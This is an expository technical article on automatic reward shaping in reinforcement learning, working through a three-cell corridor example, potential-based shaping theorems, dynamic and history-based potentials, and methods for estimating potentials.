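# Automatic Reward Shaping and Explicable Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning

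## What shaping rewards are and what it means to automate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and it defines the task. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. This reward is easy to write down but hard to learn from, because a program that moves at random almost never beats a competent opponent. Reward shaping adds further rewards during training, such as one for capturing a piece, so that useful feedback comes sooner. For years researchers wrote these extra rewards by hand. Automatic reward shaping uses a procedure to produce them, which may be a calculation from a model of the task, a search over many candidate rewards, a second learning process, or a language model that writes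 reward code.

### States, values and a three-cell corridor

The usual model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects while following it, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

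The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. V(s) is therefore the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a, and an agent that knew Q exactly could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state.

Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, in that order. The action "right" moves the agent one cell forward, except in C, where it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The action "left" moves the agent one cell back, except in A, where the agent stays in place. All other rewards are 0, and the discount is 0.9. We can compute the value of each cell by working backwards from C. From C the agent can get the reward immediately, so V(C) = 10. From B it needs one move first, so V(B) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and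 from A it needs two, so V(A) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The agent can always undo a move to the left here by turning round, but it loses time. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Saarland University, measures this kind of loss by the optimality gap, which is the return the agent gives up by taking some action once instead of the best one. Moving left from C leads one step later to B, which is worth 9, so Q(C, left) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the gap is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. A short-sighted version of the gap counts only the reward of the next step.

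| Cell | V | Q of "right" | Q of "left" | Gap of "left", all future steps | Gap of "left", next reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10 |

### Why rare rewards slow learning

The two zeros in the last column mean that in A and B the next reward is the same whichever way the agent moves, so an untrained agent has no guidance until it reaches the exit by chance. According to Devidze, an agent that receives no reward cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random. An agent that starts in A and moves left or right with equal probability needs 12 steps on average to leave the corridor, against 3 for the best policy. For n cells the average is n(n + 1), so a corridor of 100 cells takes about 10,000 steps. Escape would take much longer if "left" sent the agent all the way back to A. The agent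 would then need n consecutive moves to the right, which takes roughly two million steps on average with 20 cells.

After finding the exit once, the agent still has more to learn. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it corrects one entry, using its current estimate for the state the agent has just reached. Suppose all entries start at zero. The first exit raises only the entry for "right" in C. The entry for "right" in B can rise only on a later pass, after C's has risen, and A's can rise only after B's.

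Delay also makes it harder to tell which action led to a reward, because more actions come between the two. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) measures this with the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions the agent must make before the feedback is accurate. A task has reward horizon H if, from every state the best policy can visit, solving the task cut off after H steps gives the right first action. The definition also requires that the rewards not be too noisy to tell good plans from bad. The corridor, entered at A, has a reward horizon of 3. A two-step trial from A gives no reward whatever the agent does, while a three-step trial gives 10 for one sequence of moves and nothing for the other seven. With two actions and no randomness, the number of sequences to compare is 2 to the power H, which passes a million at H = 20.

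Laud and DeJong then proved that the amount of experience needed by a simple algorithm of their own grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. On this account, a good shaping reward works by shortening the horizon, and a task with many states can be easy if its horizon is short. The proof does not extend to the algorithms people use in practice. For Q-learning, they had only a brief experiment, in which a shorter horizon helped.

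### Adding to the task reward, or replacing it

The task reward, R, defines the task and is used to judge the agent's final performance. A shaping reward, F, is an extra reward added to R during training. The designed reward is the total reward the agent trains on, here R + F. The designer is the person or program that produces the designed reward, and the learner is the agent together with its learning algorithm.

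Suppose F adds 1 to the reward for moving right in A or B. The immediate rewards for moving right are now 1, 1 and 10, against 0 for moving left, and the reward horizon drops from 3 to 1. Under R + F, the optimal value of every cell happens to be exactly 10, and moving left always has a value exactly 1 lower than moving right. The best policy is still to walk straight out.

Another designed reward replaces the 10 with a reward of 1 for every "right", including the one out of C. The best policy under this reward never finishes the task, even though the reward seems to describe progress fairly. An agent that moves back and forth between B and C forever earns 1 on every second move, for a discounted return of about 5.3 from B, whereas going straight to the exit earns 1.9.

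Adding a shaping reward to the task reward doesn't guarantee that the same problem won't occur. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls the well-known bicycle agent of 1998 that rode in circles to collect its progress rewards, a failure that prompted the theory of policy invariance. Policy invariance means that what is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the task reward. Adding does keep the task reward in the signal, so the shaping reward can be checked against it.

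If the task reward R is known, any replacement R′ can be written as an addition to it, R + (R′ − R). The distinction between replacing a reward and adding to it therefore depends less on algebra than on whether a separate task reward exists and whether anything ties the new reward to it. In the first of Devidze's methods, a teacher gives the learner a wholly new reward, but the teacher has the task reward and constructs the new one under an explicit requirement about the task's optimal policies. In contrast, for systems such as language models trained on human comparisons of their answers, nobody has been able to write down the intended reward, and a model fitted to the comparisons stands in for it. Bahrpeyma points out that without a task reward to compare against, one cannot even ask whether the optimal policy has been preserved.

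Some methods do neither. Bahrpeyma's review sorts methods related to shaping into further classes, which it presents as its own scheme and not as standard vocabulary. A method can redistribute the existing reward. In the corridor, it could give 3, 3 and 4 for the three moves instead of 10 for the last, which leaves the undiscounted total for a straight walk unchanged. A method can also relabel an episode, scoring one that ended in B as if B had been the goal. Or it can leave the reward alone and intervene elsewhere, for instance by applying advice directly to the choice of action and fading the advice out over time. The standard theorems about shaping apply directly only to rewards that are added.

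### From hand-written rewards to automatic ones

Robotics drove much of the early work on hand-written shaping, because a physical robot has time for few trials. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) is often cited, and *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) describes one of the experiments. Four wheeled robots with grippers had to learn to forage for pucks as a group. Each had five ready-made behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting) and had to learn which one to run under each combination of four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was holding a puck. With only sixteen combinations, the task should in theory have been easy, but noise and the other robots prevented each robot from exploring them quickly and evenly.

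Mataric's remedy was to reward several goals separately and to add "progress estimators", functions that reward or penalise the robot according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. She compared this with the same rewards without the progress estimators, and with Q-learning that rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck in the home region, averaging over twenty trials. According to Laud and DeJong, her foraging work achieved better final performance within a fixed training time. All of those functions, however, came from her knowledge of foraging.

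Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, argued that designing shaping rewards by hand takes considerable effort, makes the agent less autonomous, and risks changing the optimal solution. They had the agent learn its own shaping reward from easier tasks. Their agent steered a rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target, in a world where five beacons gave off signals that faded with distance. After practising in small worlds, it learned to predict how valuable a place was from the five signal strengths, and it used those predictions as initial value estimates in a much larger world. Practising in just one small world significantly reduced, in the statistical sense, the number of steps it took to find the target for the first time. The domain was simple, and in one of the two set-ups a beacon sat right on the target, which made the signals a nearly ideal guide. The method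 also moved some of the designer's work from the reward to the predictor's inputs, and Konidaris and Barto concede that choosing those inputs, and how the predictor should learn from them, may itself be a hard design problem.

Other researchers automated other parts of reward design. According to Bahrpeyma, Marthi computed shaping rewards in 2007 by solving a simplified, abstract version of the task. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the designer on evolution and judged a reward function by how well agents with that function succeed across environments. Sorg and colleagues (2010) adjusted a reward's parameters by gradient ascent while the agent was learning. Zheng and colleagues (2018) derived a similar method for policy-gradient agents, which learn by adjusting the policy's own parameters to increase return. By 2024, the Eureka system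 was using a language model to write reward programs, training agents on them and revising the code based on the results. Bahrpeyma interprets this sequence as a shift in the source of information from the human designer to the agent's own estimates, and then to outside models. This interpretation is plausible, but the review followed citations instead of searching systematically, so it may have missed relevant work. The older methods also remain in use.

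### The general design loop

Devidze gives a scheme general enough to hold most of these methods. It starts from a task with its reward R, a target policy the designer would like the learner to reach, a learning algorithm, a set of allowed rewards, and an objective I that scores any reward in the set. Then two steps alternate for as many rounds as training lasts:

1. The designer picks the allowed reward with the highest score I, given the task reward, the target policy and the learner's policy at the end of the previous round.
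2. The learner trains on that reward and arrives at a new policy.

If πₖ is the learner's policy after round k, the designer chooses the R′ₖ that maximises I(R′ | R, target policy, πₖ₋₁), and the learner then computes πₖ from πₖ₋₁ and R′ₖ. Automating shaping means specifying this loop well enough for a machine to choose R′ₖ. This requires specifying four things, and methods differ mostly in how they do so.

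One difference between the methods is what the designer knows. In ExpRD, the first of Devidze's three methods, the designer is a teacher who has already solved the task and knows its optimal policies and action values, which for the corridor means the whole table above. Such a teacher could simply tell a robot what to do, so Devidze has in mind applications such as educational games and training simulators, where the learner is a person. When nobody has solved the task, a third method, ExploRS, has the agent design its own rewards from its experience, without a teacher. Devidze calls the two situations expert-driven and agent-driven design, and acknowledges that the distinction is less clear when the expert knows very little.

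Methods also differ in what the designer can observe about the learner. In ExpRD, the designer observes nothing and designs a single reward in advance. In the second method, ExpAdaRD, the designer looks at the learner's current policy and designs a new reward each round. In the corridor, a learner that already goes right in B and C no longer needs a shaping reward in B, so a designer that can see this could put all of the shaping reward into A. This requires access to the learner's policy, which a designer can read directly for a simulated agent but can only infer from behaviour for a human pupil.

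Designers also differ in what they maximise. Some use a formula computed from the reward itself, such as a measure of informativeness, meaning how strongly the reward separates good actions from bad ones within a few steps. A formula takes little compute to evaluate, but it is a proxy, and someone has to show that it tracks learning speed. Others use fitness, usually the task return that a learner reaches after training on the candidate reward. Fitness measures what the designer cares about, but it requires a training run for every candidate, and two runs on the same reward can differ by chance. Using fitness also puts whole runs of the second step inside the first, so an inner loop trains the learner on a fixed reward while an outer loop changes the reward according to how the learner did.

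The last is the set of allowed rewards. It can include any numbers up to some bound, or it can be limited to rewards with a particular mathematical form, programs in a given language, or rewards that are zero in most states. ExpRD uses this last restriction to keep its rewards readable. In the three-cell example, a designer that can give nonzero rewards in only two cells and must keep the 10 in C can add a reward in A or B, but not both. A designer can also use the set to require that the agent's best policy for the designed reward still be a best policy for the task.

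## Making sure the shaping reward does not change the task

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, their first version paid the agent whenever it got closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving further from it. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it received reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away, so it could keep collecting reward without ever arriving.

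The same failure can occur in the corridor. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 2 every time the agent enters B, to draw it out of A. From B the agent can step to C and back again, collecting the bonus on every second move. Discounted by one step, the first bonus is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Each later bonus is worth 0.81 times the one before, so moving back and forth forever is worth 1.8 / (1 − 0.81) = 9.47. Going straight to the exit from B is worth 9, so the best policy under the designed reward never exits.

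A smaller bonus would do no harm. With a bonus of b, circling from B is worth 0.9b / 0.19, which exceeds 9 only if b is above 1.9. This threshold equals the optimality gap of moving left from C, because the bonus has to make up for what the agent loses by turning back. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is 10(1 − γ²), which is about 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Without discounting, any positive bonus adds up to more than 10 if the agent collects it often enough.

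### Potential-based shaping

One remedy is to charge the agent for leaving a place that it was paid to enter. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose B has a potential of 2, and A, C and the exit have 0. The shaping reward is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering B and −2 for leaving it. Without discounting, these rewards would be 2 and −2, and would cancel over each loop. With discounting, one trip from B to C and back yields −2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.38, and endless trips yield −0.38 / 0.19 = −2. An agent that walks straight out also receives −2 when it leaves B, and no shaping reward after that. The shaping reward therefore gives circling no advantage over leaving. Circling is now worth −2 in total, and leaving is worth 9 − 2 = 7.

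Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any fixed potential. If F has the form above, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. The proof follows an arbitrary path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and adds up the discounted shaping rewards along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shaping reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

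The shift also applies to action values, which become Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen notes that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because the shift is the same for every policy. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return under the designed reward also falls 0.5 short under the task reward. This is useful because training usually stops before reaching the optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma explains, it applies when the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards and wants a shaping reward, computed from single steps, that is certain to preserve the optimal policies. Apart from rescaling the reward, only the potential form guarantees this. Any other form fails to preserve the optimal policies in some task, but not necessarily in the designer's own, so the converse does not rule out every other kind of shaping.

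The bonus of 1 for moving right in A or B, used earlier to shorten the corridor's reward horizon, isn't potential-based, because an agent that moves from B to C and back gains 1 with no penalty for returning. With an exit reward of 10, the bonus left the best policy unchanged. If the exit reward were only 4, leaving from B would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, less than the 5.3 from moving back and forth and collecting the bonus on every second move. A designer can use a bonus like this safely only by knowing enough about the task to rule out such a case.

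### The value function as a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including useless ones. The most informative choice is the task's own optimal value function, V. In the corridor it gives these designed rewards:

| Cell | Potential | Designed reward for "right" | Designed reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 |
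| C | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |

The last column shows the negative of each optimality gap. This is true in general, because the expected value of R + γV(s′) is Q(s, a), and subtracting V(s) gives Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the negative of the gap. A learner can now identify the best action in each cell from the next reward alone, so the reward horizon falls from 3 to 1.

A designer who has V has already solved the task. Klassen concludes that a good potential approximates V, and the methods that compute potentials mostly differ in where they get the approximation. A poor approximation slows learning but does not change the optimal policies.

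### Where episodes end

The proof dropped the term γ^TΦ(s_T) because it approaches zero in an infinite episode. If an episode ends after T steps, the term remains, and if its size depends on where or when the agent stops, it acts as a reward for stopping there.

Suppose the corridor has a second door, to the left of A, that ends the episode with no reward. A potential learned from data might be too high at this door, with a value of 10. Under the designed reward, going through it from A is then worth 0.9 × 10 − Φ(A) = 9 − Φ(A), while walking to the real exit is worth only 8.1 − Φ(A), so the agent takes the wrong door.

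The standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this rule changes the solution the learner converges to. The rule applies even to goal states. In the table above, the potential rises to 10 in C and drops to zero at the exit, where the task reward of 10 makes up the difference. The leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions, and setting the terminal potential to zero is the simplest way to ensure that. If the potential is learned, the designer has to set these zeros explicitly, because learning does not guarantee them. In tasks with a fixed time limit, the potential must also be zero when time runs out.

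### Shaping as a first guess

For a learner that stores its action values in a table, a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the task reward but whose initial values for each state s are higher by the potential Φ(s).

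Suppose V is the potential, the first learner's table starts at zero, and both learners move left from B. The first receives −1.71 and changes its entry by that amount times the learning rate. The second receives 0, adds 0.9 × 8.1 for its estimate of A, and subtracts its current estimate of 9, which also gives −1.71. With a learning rate of one half, the two entries become −0.855 and 8.145, which still differ by 9, the potential of B. Wiewiora proved by induction that all later updates also match, provided the two learners have the same experiences.

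They can also be expected to behave alike, because most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the entries of one state. These rules include greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and the softmax rule, which makes actions with higher entries more probable. Adding 9 to both of B's entries leaves the difference between them unchanged. Wiewiora therefore advised designers with discrete states to fill in the starting table and drop the shaping reward.

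The equivalence also explains how a potential can be safe and still slow learning down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to reach a goal and its initial estimates are too low, finding the goal for the first time can take a number of steps exponential in the size of the task. Optimistic estimates keep that number polynomial if the environment is deterministic. In the corridor, the potential of 2 on B is a misleading guess. Stepping back from C to B gives an immediate reward of 1.8, so the agent is likely to keep returning to B at first.

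A neural network has no table of values to fill in, and changing its value for one state can also change its values for others. Wiewiora left continuous states for later work, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear approximators. He also cites Müller and Kudenko's 2025 finding that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. In theory, the constant does not affect which policies are optimal, but it changes the reward of each ordinary step by (γ − 1) times the constant. With a constant of 10 and a discount of 0.9, that adds −1 to each step.

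### Potentials that change during training

Many automatic methods keep revising the potential, for instance because they build it from the agent's improving value estimates. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed one. As Bahrpeyma recounts, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 by timing the two terms separately. The charge for leaving a state uses the potential in force at departure, and the payment for entering the next one uses the potential in force on arrival:

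F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The amount added for arriving at step k and the amount subtracted for leaving at step k + 1 then use the same potential value, so they cancel as before. Suppose B's potential is 2 when the agent leaves, and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent returns from C. The agent loses 2 on leaving, gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on returning, and loses 5 when it leaves again to exit. The discounted total is −2 + 4.05 − 4.05 = −2, the same as if the agent had exited the first time it left B.

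The potentials must stay bounded over time, and terminal potentials must stay fixed, usually at zero. A more serious restriction is that the guarantee holds only over states that include everything the potential depends on. If the potential follows a timetable, the state needs to include only the time as well. If it depends on the learner's network weights or stored data, the state would have to include those too. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance over such an enlarged state does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policies. This affects many of the methods that cite the theorem, because they take the potential from the agent's own value estimates, which depend on its weights or stored data.

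Experience replay can break the guarantee. Many learners store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, often long after they happened. Suppose the buffer holds a step from B to C and a step from C to B, both recorded when B had a potential of 2. The potential of B has since risen to 5, and the training code recomputes the arrival terms but leaves the departure terms as recorded. The step from C to B now gives a reward of 4.5, while the step from B to C still gives −2. One loop yields −2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 2.05, so endless looping is worth 2.05 / 0.19 = 10.8, compared with 7 for leaving from B in the same data. The mismatch adds a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to every entry to B without subtracting it on departure, well above the limit of 1.9 beyond which such a bonus is harmful.

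Recomputing both terms from the current potential removes the gain. Leaving B then subtracts 5 from the return, endless looping is worth −5, and leaving for good is worth 4. One simple way to do this is to store only the task reward and compute the whole shaping reward each time the learner trains. The learner then faces an ordinary fixed-potential problem each time, but the rewards change again when the potential is next revised. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not establish how well a learner copes with this sequence of problems.

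### Lending the bonus and taking it back

Intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, are harder to fit into this form. A typical one is given for novelty, so its size depends on what the agent has seen before and not only on the states at either end of the step. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to convert such rewards. The method gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts their accumulated total at the last step of the episode.

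With the harmful bonus of 2 for entering B, an agent that walks straight out from A receives 2 on its first step and a penalty of 2 / 0.81 = 2.47 on its third and last step. The penalty is larger than the bonus because it is discounted over two more steps. An agent that makes one extra trip from C to B receives two bonuses and a penalty of 5.52 on its fifth and last step. In both cases, the discounted bonuses and penalty sum to zero.

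Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion on two small grid tasks, one with a locked door and its key. They found that it kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the proof to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, but only for episodic tasks. The bonus for a step also must not depend on the agent's later actions, which excludes bonuses awarded in retrospect.

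The final penalty can become very large in long episodes. With a discount of 0.99 and a thousand steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. A generalisation by the same group, which Bahrpeyma describes, lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus, as long as all of it is taken back by the end of the episode. If the designer takes it back one step later, with a discount of 0.9, the agent receives 2 on entering B and loses 2.22 on leaving. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with a potential of 2.22 on B.

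*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects a bonus only where it would mislead the agent. According to Bahrpeyma, the method keeps separate estimates of the task value and the bonus value. If an action is worse than the current policy's average on the task but the bonuses make it look at least average overall, the method lowers its reward until it looks slightly worse than average. If an action is at least average on the task but the bonuses make it look worse, the method raises its reward.

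In the corridor, suppose the current policy walks straight out and the value estimates are exact. Moving left from C has a task value of 8.1 and a bonus of 2, for a total of 10.1, compared with 10 for leaving. The correction subtracts slightly more than 0.1, which brings the bonus just below the limit of 1.9. It also adds a penalty of slightly more than 0.09 for stepping back from B to A, because that step would let the agent enter B again. The agent still receives the full bonus of 2 when it first enters B from A.

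This method does not require episodes or the restriction on later actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it kept the benefit of the intrinsic reward, while the group's earlier corrections did no better than training without an intrinsic reward. The guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy. The corrections also depend on accurate value estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when the agent relies most on the bonus.

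### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to cancelling every bonus at the end of an episode. What the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next, so a potential that measures the value of information should not drop to zero between episodes. They also note that Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials does not cover episodic tasks.

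Their alternative treats learning as a decision process, known as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state consists of the agent's physical state and its full history h of states, actions and rewards. A potential φ can then depend on the history, and the shaping reward is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). The potential can therefore reflect both how good the agent's position is and how much the agent has learned.

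The exact guarantee concerns meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a learning algorithm over many tasks drawn from some distribution. In this setting, a shaping reward is certain to preserve the optimal learning algorithm if and only if it has this potential form. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot-machine arms that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, in random order, and allowed ten pulls. They used the number of pulls of whichever arm had paid out first as the potential. Shaping with this potential helped the outer process find good strategies sooner, and the result was still optimal. When they used the same number directly as a bonus, the trained agents stuck with the first arm that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

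For ordinary reinforcement learning the guarantee is weaker. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε > 0, the best policy under the designed reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible task return. The shaping rewards in an episode telescope, so only the potential at the end of the episode depends on the policy. Because that potential is bounded and never falls, it can eventually rise by less than ε, and so can't favour any policy by more than ε. The theorem doesn't give a time by which this happens.

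The number of different actions tried so far is such a potential. With a hundred levers, only one of which gave a reward, shaping with this potential made the agent try more levers early on and still settle on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour, which never runs out, kept the agent switching between the right lever and the others.

Their largest experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The task reward is −1 per step. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimum but did not help learning, possibly because each roll back down cancelled the reward from the climb. The car learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was the greatest distance reached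 so far, smoothed over time, which never falls when the car rolls back. These results are averages over ten runs in one simple environment, but they show that a shaping reward with a stronger guarantee can be less useful.

Lidayan and colleagues also show how to fix curiosity bonuses, which reward prediction errors and can keep an agent watching a television that changes channels at random. They split the bonus into two potentials. The first, an ordinary one, reflects how surprising a place is to a fixed model, so the agent earns nothing by staying there. The second records the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching random channels cannot raise indefinitely.

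### Conditions a designer can choose among

The table runs from the strongest guarantee to the weakest and includes some approaches not covered above. In ExpRD, Devidze uses a one-sided condition, under which some of the task's optimal policies may no longer be optimal once the reward is changed. Other methods let the influence of the shaping reward fade, so that the learner ends up solving the original task. Bahrpeyma's example is a method by Marom and Rosman in which prior beliefs about the reward have less influence as experience accumulates. Many methods have no proof and rely on measuring task return.

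| What the designer can count on | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The ranking of all policies stays the same | A fixed potential, zero wherever an episode ends |
| The ranking stays the same over a state that includes whatever drives the changes | A changing potential with correctly timed terms, bounded and zero wherever an episode ends |
| The set of optimal policies stays the same in tasks with episodes | Bonuses that do not depend on later actions and that the agent repays in full by the end |
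| The set of optimal policies stays the same once training has settled | Corrections from sound value estimates, and training that ends in a stable policy |
| No wrong policy becomes optimal, but some right ones may drop out | Enough knowledge of the task's solution to check the designed reward against it |
| The learner reaches the task's own solution in the limit | A shaping influence that fades to nothing, and a learner that still converges |
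| The best policy under the designed reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the task's best return | A bounded potential over the agent's history that never falls during training |
| No formal guarantee | Regular measurement of return under the task reward alone |

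## Computing potentials from models, data and value estimates

The optimal value function V is the most informative potential. Using it makes every state's optimal value under the designed reward zero, which leaves the learner less to learn. But Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, point out that this is circular, because the designer would have to solve the task first to find V. Practical methods therefore estimate V from sources that are easier to obtain, such as a simplified model, the learner's own estimates, other tasks, or logs of another agent's behaviour.

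### How accurate a potential has to be

Let e(s) = Φ(s) − V(s) be the error of the potential in state s. If an action a leads from s to s′, its designed reward is on average

−gap(s, a) + γe(s′) − e(s).

The last term is the same for every action in s, so it cannot change which action looks best. The potential's errors can mislead the learner only when they differ between the states the actions lead to. In cell A of the corridor, moving left has a gap of 0.81 and keeps the agent in A, while moving right leads to B. The next reward is therefore higher for moving right, the better action, as long as the error in A exceeds the error in B by less than 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. A potential that is 3 too high in both cells does not change how the two actions rank.

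If the designer knows only that no error is larger than δ, in the worst case the estimate is δ too high in A and δ too low in B. Then δ has to stay below 0.45, or about 5.6% of V(A). With a discount of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.5%, because a wasted step reduces the return much less. Few estimates are this accurate, but most learners look further ahead than one reward, and neighbouring states often have similar errors.

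Suppose a designer gets the corridor backwards and assigns potentials of 10, 9 and 8.1 to A, B and C.

| Cell | Potential | Designed reward for "right" | Designed reward for "left" | Long-run value of "right" | Long-run value of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1.9 | −1 | −1.9 | −2.71 |
| B | 9 | −1.71 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| C | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

The next reward is now higher for "left" in A and B. The long-run value is still higher for "right" in every cell, by the original gaps of 0.81, 1.71 and 1.9, so the best policy is unchanged. Suppose an agent has so far learned only the next rewards. It picks the action with the higher one nine times out of ten, and chooses at random if they are equal. Starting from A, it takes 3.6 steps on average to leave the corridor with V as the potential, 7.6 without shaping, and 122 with the reversed potential. With the reversed potential,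 it recovers only as its estimates begin to include what happens after the next step.

The same error would be worse if the designer used the estimated values directly as rewards. An agent rewarded with the reversed value of each cell it entered could earn a return of 100 by staying in A, but only about 24 by walking out. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), which learns values from observation alone, gives this kind of trap as its reason for offering a potential-based version.

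There is less theory about how shaping speeds up learning than about its safety. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that few formal results explain how shaping reduces the experience a learner needs. They add shaped rewards to a novelty-based exploration scheme and prove that particular choices of shaping make it more sample-efficient while retaining its eventual performance. Their result covers only those choices within that scheme, so it does not show that a rough potential will speed up an arbitrary learner.

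### Solving a simpler version of the task

The method Marthi published in 2007 gets its estimate by solving an abstract version of the task. In general, a designer can do this in four steps:

1. Group similar states together.
2. Estimate how the agent moves between groups and what rewards it collects.
3. Solve this smaller task by value iteration, which repeatedly resets each group's value to the best available reward plus the discounted value of the next group, until the values stop changing.
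4. Give every state the value of its group as its potential.

For a corridor of 100 cells, the designer might use ten blocks of ten cells. Inside a block the potential is constant, so the shaping reward is the same in both directions. The potential rises only when the agent crosses into the next block, which is at most ten moves away. The reward horizon therefore falls from 100 to about 10, and the number of move sequences to compare falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to about a thousand. However, if the model omits a wall between two blocks, the potential draws the agent towards the wall, and the agent has to learn the way round from the task reward.

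Some tasks come with a ready-made abstraction, such as a reward machine. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a small set of stages with rules for moving between them, that tracks the agent's progress. For example, a task might have one stage before the agent finds a key, another while it carries the key, and a last one after it opens a door. The designer runs value iteration on the stages alone, with a lower discount factor than in training, and uses the value of the current stage as the potential.

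Suppose opening the door is worth 1 and the discount for the stages is 0.9. The value is then 1 with the key and 0.9 without it. With a training discount of 0.99, picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09, and every earlier step gives −0.009. This calculation needs no model of the building, but without one the potential doesn't help the agent find the key.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested this kind of shaping on a safety problem. The system trains a task policy and a backup policy, which takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. An automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking a safety rule. The backup policy learns to avoid a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule, and the shaping adds a penalty for moving closer to a violation.

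In a 15-by-15 grid where the agent's moves sometimes slipped, this shaping slightly destabilised learning, and RECREG settled on a suboptimal result. The shaping did more harm to a simpler method, Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations, whose policy collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different potential, based on the number of automaton moves needed to return to the initial stage, helped both methods.

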